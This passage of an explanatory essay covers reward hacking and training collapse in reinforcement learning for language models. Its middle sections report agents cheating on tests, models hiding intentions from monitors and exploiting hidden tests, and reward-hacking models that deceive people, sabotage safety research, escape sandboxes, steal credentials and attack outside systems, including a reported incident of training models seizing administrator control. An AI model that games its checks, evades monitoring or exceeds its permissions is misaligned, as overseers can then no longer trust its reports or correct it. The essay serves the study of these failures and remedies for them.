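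This guarantee requires a lot of data. With n validation examples, ε is roughly √(K/n), ignoring constants. If K is 100 and n is 10,000, ε is about 10 percentage points, so the gate would reject any improvement smaller than about 20 points. Halving ε requires four times as many examples. The guarantee also limits the number of changes. If the agent's initial error rate is 30%, the best predictor in the set has an error rate of 10%, and τ is one point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. To go further, someone has to raise K, which requires more validation data.

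Wang and colleagues assume that examples come independently from a fixed distribution, but a reinforcement-learning agent changes its own data as it learns. Their result is therefore a baseline for such agents, not a guarantee. They also require the gate to be protected, because an agent that can edit it may have a reason to weaken it.

A long run also gives the gate many chances to make a mistake. Lu calculates that a test that accepts a useless change a quarter of the time has a 37/64 (58%) chance of accepting it at least once in three tries. If errors are independent, a modest number of repeated checks can control this risk. When each check wrongly accepts a bad change at most a third of the time, Lu's formula shows that a majority vote of 179 checks per decision keeps the chance of any false acceptance in 1,000 decisions below 5%. For a million decisions, 303 checks per decision are enough.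 Repeated checks by one judge don't meet the independence requirement if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

### Are the three conditions enough?

The strongest evidence that a correct reward isn't enough to keep the loop stable comes from training runs that had one. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which Lin trained language models to write code, with rewards from a pass-or-fail check. Pass@1 rose and then collapsed within a run, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties for drifting too far from earlier versions of the model didn't prevent it. Absolute Zero also declined in the 15-round comparison, even though Python determined the right answers.

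Schaul could reply, perhaps correctly, that these policies lost variety and so no longer met the coverage condition. But that would mean the learning algorithm can destroy coverage during training, even when the tasks and the verifier are good. Schaul treats the details of the algorithm as a matter of efficiency, and writes that with enough experience and computation the eventual outcome "seems a foregone conclusion". Lin's results suggest that it isn't, and that an algorithm's stability has to be tested separately.

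## How does reward hacking spoil the loop?

A verifier's most dangerous errors are the ones an agent can learn to trigger, because training then rewards the agent for triggering them. Raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In a 2016 example, an agent steering a boat in a racing game earned points for picking up bonuses, so it drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

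The fix for reward hacking depends on its cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes faulty rewards, which designers have to rewrite, from loosely built environments, where they have to fix bugs or enforce rules they had taken for granted. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### A formal definition

Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the reward people really want, and J_proxy(π) what it earns under the reward used in training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

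J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A change from π to π′ would then look like progress in training and be a step backwards in fact.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), but its true reward is lower (1 against 2), so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward.

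That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same result holds when only policies that score nearly as high as possible are considered.

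The theorem is less restrictive than it may seem. It doesn't apply when the reward is exactly what people want, as with winning at Go. It also counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle neglect them and solve climate change, scoring low on the proxy but high on the true reward, but Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody needs to worry about that. Training on a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, either. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

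The proof also requires a set of policies in which every action probability can change slightly and independently. A neural network has far fewer parameters than the number of situations it might be used in, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the policies one network can represent. For a finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But a designer would still have to find that proxy and work out whether it would be useful for training.

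### How a trick overtakes the right answers

The definition says when hacking is possible. To see how it takes over, recall the simple learning rule that makes each accepted answer slightly more probable and then rescales. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of ordinary wrong answers, and every answer that uses a certain trick. Before rescaling, the probability of right answers grows as exp(0.9t) and that of the trick as exp(t), where t is training time in suitable units. The ratio of trick answers to right answers therefore grows as

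exp(t) / exp(0.9t) = exp(0.1t)

If there is one trick answer for every million right ones at the start, the two draw level when exp(0.1t) reaches a million, which takes about 138 time units. If 20% of answers are right at the start, training goes as follows:

| Time | Right answers | Trick answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Almost none | 0.50 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Almost none | 0.90 |
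| 100 | 98% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 138 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 160 | 10% | 90% | 0.99 |
| 180 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 1.00 |

The reward never falls. It rises quickly, plateaus for a long time and then rises again, so someone watching only the reward would miss that nearly all the real skill disappears during the second rise. Measuring the verifier's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the trick is too rare at the start to affect the error rates.

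The trick spreads only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts right answers. The trick would die out if the verifier accepted it 85% of the time, and it would never gain on the right answers if the verifier accepted all of them. It has an advantage here because the verifier wrongly rejects some right answers, an error that looks harmless.

The calculation follows averages, but a real policy has to produce the trick by chance before training can reinforce it. Among the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, a one-in-a-million trick would have appeared about five times on average. Discovery is more likely in a longer run, or when the trick is more common at the start. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models that could edit both a program and its tests, and found that a very small share of cheating examples in the imitation stage was enough to cause hacking in models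 that otherwise resisted it. In the calculation, raising the initial ratio from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the time to parity from 138 units to 46.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers first measured this pattern carefully with learned reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

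The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula returns to zero, the starting quality, at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. Another method, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, fitted d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

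Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner.

Random noise can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions, then expected true quality rises with the proxy score at the rate

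Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. For it to fall, the noise must have a differently shaped distribution, or the errors must depend on what the answers contain, as in the trick example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula fitted well there, but so did a simple quadratic in d, which makes the curve's exact shape less certain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and works towards one.

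The bigger change is that companies now train agents. In 2022, a chatbot could exploit a reward model only by writing text that the model overrated, but an agent in 2026 can run programs, search the internet and sometimes reach the software that scores it. The finding that larger policies are no worse may not apply to these agents, since greater ability gives them more ways to cheat.

### How often current agents cheat

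Rates of cheating in 2026 run from under 1% to about 80%, depending on the model and even more on the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of them. The evaluator METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a programming test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In June, Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix real software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successes the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

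Companies' own safety reports also include some figures on cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems in one condition and 20% in another, the lowest rates of the models compared. The tests for these problems contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls.

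The newest independent results show a wide gap between developers in how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

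| Model | Rate | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Runs with cheating, 25 scenarios | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | The same | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | The same | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | Successful software fixes that used a known solution | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% | Attempts at one programming test that included an attempt to cheat | Rogero |

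The table isn't evidence of a steady decline in cheating, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as cheating. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also cheat on harder versions. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

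A low cheating rate may also mean that the model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one deliberately exploitable task, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed its predecessor's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit an accidental flaw in a task from another benchmark. peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative, but they make it hard to tell how much of the recent improvement would hold outside tests.

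### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A hacked reward wastes training, and it can also teach the agent broader misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers gave a model knowledge of possible exploits and then trained it on programming tasks from its real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for doing these things. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, as Rogero recounts.

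Anthropic followed this up on a larger scale in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

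The model behaved well when there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no attempts by the model to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task. Sabotage of research did appear in the earlier study, so the form of the wider misbehaviour seems to depend on the details of training. Because the model looked normal in ordinary tests, such tests would be a poor way to detect that a loop had gone wrong.

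Imitation can spread cheating in a similar way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of cheating that did minor harm, successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the increase may overstate how much cheating would spread to other kinds of tasks.

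A real incident followed the same course as these experiments. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. According to Rogero, OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. Soon after, they attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind such incidents.

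### Could the reward be corrected as the agent learns?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function, rather than expecting designers to write a perfect reward in advance. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combine measurable signals to suit the user's goal. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", or exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The user's reports of how satisfied they were would adjust the combination over time.

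Silver has suggested that this could make agents safer. A system told to make paperclips would detect when its output began to distress people, and its reward would change before it covered the world with paperclips. He added that much research was still needed.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motives, thinks the plan would fail because an agent could hack any signal on the list (Byrnes 2025, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). An agent could raise a step count by attaching the tracker to a machine that shakes it. If the reward includes user satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into giving good reports. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something harmful once a capable agent pursues it hard enough.

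He grants that developers can usually fix such problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He worries most about an agent that plans well enough to expect this, because it would have a reason to hide the problem or prevent the correction. The method would then work for years and fail when the consequences were most serious.

A reader of the essay suggested that developers may have to largely solve reward hacking to reach extreme capabilities. This has some merit, because an agent that fakes its results is a bad engineer and learns nothing about the task from the time it spends on tricks. Companies that want useful agents therefore have a strong commercial reason to remove hacking. Byrnes replied that he expected them to correct the flagrant dishonesty of early-2025 models very soon and without new ideas.

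That took longer than he expected. High rates persisted well into 2026, and low ones appeared only late in the year. Developers also have a commercial incentive to fix the hacks they can see, because those lower the results they care about, but little commercial reason to fix hacks that fool them too. An agent might cheat rarely enough to be very useful and still cheat in the few cases where nobody can check.

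The experiment by Qi and colleagues gives each side some support. Byrnes takes the habits a language model learns from human text as some reason to trust the apparent kindness of today's models. Enough hackable training overcame those habits whenever a grader was in view, which supports his warning. But the model didn't resist correction or plan beyond its current task, and the catastrophe he describes requires an agent that does both.

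### What the remedies achieve

**Stronger tests** reduce how often tricks earn reward. In the calculation above, a trick dies out once the verifier accepts it less often than right answers. The sources in Rogero's review generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces cheating. But closing one route leaves others open, and agents often escalate. When one developer blocked a site that contained answers, its agents tried other commands to reach it. Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

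Hidden tests are useful mainly for measurement. In the trick example, the pass rate on a separate test that rejected the trick would drop from 90% to about 9% by time 160, while the training reward climbed to 0.99. Engineers could then stop the run and go back to an earlier version. The test has to stay out of the reward, or the policy will start to fit it too. The agent also must not be able to find the test. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

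A monitor can read an agent's attempts and penalize the ones that cheat, but the cheating it misses can still spread. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of trick answers, and the other 1% use a subtler form. The subtle form starts at one in a hundred million and becomes as common as right answers after about 184 time units, instead of 138 without the penalty. The penalty delays the takeover, but the policy that eventually takes over is one the monitor can't detect. In practice, too, when developers included a monitor of a model's written reasoning in the reward, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

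Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to avoid this. When their monitor detects a hack, training stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete when training ends. This can remove even hacks that the monitor missed, perhaps because detected and undetected cheating come from the same tendency. So far they have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

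Early stopping works well if someone knows when to stop. In the trick example, any time between 20 and 100 would work. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model acts much like early stopping, because it ended the run sooner without improving the gold score at any given distance from that model. As with the self-play loops, stopping keeps the gains made so far, but further gains require engineers to repair the reward and start again.

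Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, and just as often when asked not to cheat. The rate was 70% when it was asked not to "reward hack" and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer intended.

A stranger approach, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model then learns to cheat as a way of following instructions, and the habit is less likely to spread into deception or sabotage. Anthropic's 2025 study found that this helped, though Rogero notes that the reasons are poorly understood. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. The effect may also depend on how the model is taught that hacking is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026)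 trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good conduct, and found that this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

None of these methods repairs the reward. Inoculation limits what a model learns from cheating, but the model still cheats, and training still reinforces the cheating. Training a model towards a good character first has the same limitation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained this way still learned to hack when researchers rewarded them for it in programming tasks.

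### When real improvement continues

Reward hacking stops improvement on a task once the trick crowds out honest attempts. When every rollout in a group passes by using the trick, the update is zero. Closing the loophole late doesn't restore the skill right away. At time 180 in the example, only 1.5% of answers are right, so if the loophole were closed then, about 90% of groups would contain no success to learn from. Engineers would do better to return to a version saved before the trick became dominant.

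Hacking and improvement can coexist for a long time. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality kept rising to a peak even as the gap between it and the proxy score widened. Hacking on one task can also coexist with improvement on another. GRPO compares attempts only within one problem, so a trick that works in one environment doesn't reduce the credit for honest attempts in another. The damage spreads between tasks only through the network they share, as it did in Anthropic's experiments.

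This helps to explain why both widespread cheating and proofs of famous conjectures appeared in 2026. When the task is to prove a fixed statement in Lean, passing the checker is almost the same as achieving the goal, so an agent has little to gain from anything except a proof. The checker doesn't protect against a poor choice of statements, which is how the self-play runs drifted into pointless theorems. Protection is weaker still when the reward comes from sensors, customers or a model's opinion, and an agent would have to learn most new facts about the world from these sources.

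Even when an agent is improving, cheating makes the improvement hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same software tasks, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. A developer with scores like these can't easily tell whether another round of training has made the agent better at the work or just better at passing the test.

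## Why do long training runs collapse?

Long runs can also fail when the agent has no way to game its reward. Accuracy levels off early, or it rises for hundreds of steps and then falls, sometimes almost to zero. Researchers use "collapse" for at least four such failures, which have different causes and need different remedies.

| Failure | What happens | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | The policy concentrates on answers that already work and stops trying others | Entropy near zero and flat accuracy |
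| Collapse of a self-made reward | The model learns to agree with itself instead of being right | Agreement rises while accuracy falls |
| Model collapse | Each model trains on a sample of its predecessor's output and loses rare cases | Fewer distinct outputs in each generation |
| Loss of plasticity | The network gets worse at learning anything new | Lower accuracy on later tasks than on equally hard earlier ones |

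### Entropy collapse

A policy's entropy H measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, averaged over its answers. The policy is choosing among roughly e^H tokens at each position, or about 2.7 when H is 1. When H is 0, it has only one token to choose from at each position, so it always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in every run where nobody intervened to keep it up. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of a run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The test score R followed

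R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The score thus rises in proportion as the number of choices falls. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a policy choosing between two tokens on average scores 40%, one choosing among 1.5 scores 50%, and one with no choice left scores 60%. This last value, b − a, is the ceiling at zero entropy. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1%.

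The formula gives a lower score for higher entropy, so adding randomness to a finished policy would only move it back along the curve. A useful remedy has to put the run on a better curve. KL-Cov, one of two remedies that Cui and colleagues propose, does this by penalizing changes in the probabilities of the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using the method in an open-source training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 40.6, compared with 38.6 for GRPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2, compared with 45.8, on a 32-billion-parameter model. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method as well as the model, as Khatri and colleagues found with their S-shaped curves.

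### Why a perfect verifier doesn't prevent it

Policy-gradient training favours whatever the policy already does often. Consider a simple policy that keeps a separate score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. An average update changes the score of answer y in proportion to

π(y) (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. Suppose the policy solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.4, so A's score changes by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Method A gains three times as much, although the verifier treats both methods alike. Ideal training, by the reweighting formula, would have kept them in proportion.

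Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out the corresponding effect for single tokens:

| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a failed answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A policy mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so in successful answers, more updates lower entropy than raise it. As entropy falls, the policy samples rare tokens even less often, which makes entropy fall faster.

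The algorithm's settings also contribute. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on updates from above-average answers lowers entropy, while the limit on updates from below-average answers raises it. Engineers can therefore steer entropy by adjusting the two limits. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) varies them during a run, for example to make entropy rise and then fall.

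### Keeping entropy up

Luo and colleagues give 10% more weight to the rarest tenth of the tokens in successful answers whenever entropy drops below 0.3, and return to ordinary training once it recovers. They compared this with an improved version of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the comparison run, entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps, and accuracy on AIME problems stopped improving at about the same time. With the extra weight, accuracy kept rising until the run ended at step 5,000. The model trained with the extra weight reached 44.2% on AIME 2024, against 37.1% for the comparison run, and throughout training it solved more problems within 32 attempts.

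The correction has to be small and switch off. When Luo and colleagues left it on permanently, 5% extra weight was enough to make entropy grow steadily, and doubling the weight made training diverge. An older remedy, adding an entropy bonus to the reward, is just as hard to tune. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) explains that on answers thousands of tokens long, a small bonus hardly increases exploration, while a large one can push the policy towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

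*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, increases the pressure to explore only after a collapse. If entropy keeps falling while the reward has levelled off, the system goes back to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Early in training the agent explores enough anyway, and extra pressure could stop it from using what it has just discovered.

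### Which variety disappears

Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign, since a policy that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the methods with the highest entropy were not consistently the most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71% of the MATH500 problems. In all 12 trained models, failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones, so a method that keeps total entropy high may be preserving mostly mistakes.

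Yu and colleagues propose counting the distinct methods among a model's correct solutions. They define the effective number of methods as exp(H_m), where H_m is the entropy of the distribution over methods. Four equally common methods count as 4, but if one of them accounts for 97% of the solutions and the others 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.2. The effective number fell in every trained model for which they could report it. Models with more remaining methods tended to solve more problems over many attempts, but this link is tentative. They trained each model only once with each training method, so chance may explain some of the differences between training methods.

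One of their runs used Clip-Cov, the other remedy for entropy collapse from Cui and colleagues. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that ended with a result in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every attempt failed, all the attempts in most groups received the same reward, so training had almost no signal for correcting the model.

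### Learning to agree instead of being right

A model can also produce its own reward by treating its most common answer as correct. R-Zero did this, and its performance declined after several rounds of self-play. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,398 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement among its answers rose sharply. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

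Such a policy maximizes the reward, because the reward measures only agreement. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It does the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agree, so it receives the full reward both times.

The early success is harder to explain, since many of the majority answers are wrong from the start. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes it to the questions sharing one network. In a typical batch, a question's own update causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and updates from the other questions cause the rest. If each question contributes one unit, useful updates over 100 questions add up to about 100 units because they share a direction,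 while unrelated errors partly cancel and add up to about √100 = 10 units, as in a random walk. In the first batch of one run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made a right answer more likely on 82% of them.

Label errors stop cancelling out when they push the update in the same direction. Reversing 30% of the true labels at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length destroyed it. "Always answer 0" is also a single rule that applies to every question, which probably explains why training can appear to go well for hundreds of steps and then fail quickly. Wilson and colleagues examined checkpoints only up to step 20, so they did not observe this change.

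### When a wrong answer locks in

A model can settle on an answer to an individual question long before the whole run collapses, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued some runs to 300 steps, and the winning answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

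When two answers start out close, chance in the first few votes can decide between them. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own separate score, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

P(Y > g / (σ√η))

where Y is a standard normal random number, g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the step size and σ is a constant that measures the noise in the votes. Suppose the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles g/√η, and its chance falls to about 15%. Smaller steps thus make luck less important, but they also make the model more likely to lock into its initial favourite, right or wrong. In a real network the answers share parameters, which can shift the odds towards either one.

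The damage is greatest when the model starts out mostly wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 problems, where its majority answers were almost never right. Agreement among its answers approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

### How far self-made rewards can go

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for a stable version. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with five self-made rewards and tuned four settings for them. In nearly every version, performance rose and then fell. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

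The type of failure depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was low average entropy, the model filled its answers with repetition. Models rewarded by majority voting declined more slowly.

He and colleagues conclude that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. They prove that majority-vote training converges on the initial majority answer, assuming that answer always remains the majority. This explains why the model's answers to individual questions become fixed, but it doesn't cover a model that ends up answering 0 to everything, because its majority answer has changed on most questions. The experiments support the broader conclusion better than the theorem does.

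Small sets of questions are an exception. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Accuracy on other problems rose even when the 32 training problems were chosen because the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. With so few questions, the model soon gives the same answer to each one every time, without having to learn a general rule for making its answers match. The updates then shrink to zero, which also ends the improvement.

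*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested remedies for larger problem sets. Stopping training at peak performance works, and testing the model on a held-out 1% of the problems, with true answers, is enough to find the peak. Taking the majority answers from a frozen copy of the starting model kept training stable with about the same gains, and training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks the model's answers to each question against its answers to a reworded version, and its votes stayed accurate where the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. None of these remedies gives the model a new source of correct answers to learn from.

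A model's own judgement can work better when checking is much easier than answering. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own arithmetic. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and the model kept improving.

### Copies of copies

Papers on majority voting often call the failure they describe "model collapse", but Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced that term for a different process. In their best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

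Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose each generation consists of 100 samples drawn at random from the previous one. Let V be its variety, the chance that two random picks from it differ. Two picks from the new generation land on the same sample with probability 1/100, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old generation, which differ with probability V. The expected variety of the new generation is therefore

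(1 − 1/100) V = 0.99 V

If each generation of a model is trained only on 100 samples from the previous one, its variety falls by 1% per generation, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). Rare cases are lost fastest. Something that makes up 1% of one generation has a 37% chance of being absent from the next, and then it cannot reappear later. With 10,000 samples per generation, the model would still have 99% of its variety after 100 generations.

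Far less variety is lost if the old data stays in the training set. Suppose each batch of 100 samples joins a pool that already contains the original data and all earlier batches. When the pool holds t batches, the next one makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the new pool and is expected to reduce variety by a fraction 1/(100(t + 1)²). Over infinitely many generations, these losses add up to only about 0.6%. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that the error stays bounded when data accumulates, and they found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

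Zenil and colleagues conclude that the share of synthetic data does not by itself determine the outcome, because replacing old data has such different effects from adding to it. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a minuscule fraction of synthetic data can cause collapse, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The two findings seem to conflict, but "collapse" in the second means that a larger training set stops improving the model, which can happen even when the error is bounded.

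Reinforcement learning with an independent verifier differs from training a model on all of its own outputs because it selects among them. A mistake that appears by chance fails the check and becomes rarer, whereas resampling without a check would be as likely to make it more common as rarer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* calls it an open question how far findings about model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

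The verifier does not protect variety among right answers in this way, because they all earn the same reward. If a method accounts for 1% of a policy's attempts at a problem, a group of eight rollouts will not include it 92% of the time, and the updates then reinforce only other methods. Wang and colleagues' bare self-play loop lost variety among its correct solutions even though it checked answers against the true ones. Keeping old solutions in the training data might help too, but it would mean training on actions that the current policy would no longer take.

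### Networks that stop learning

A run with good rewards and varied data can still stall because the network no longer learns well. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. The pairs were random, so the later tasks were no harder. With standard training, accuracy still fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves.

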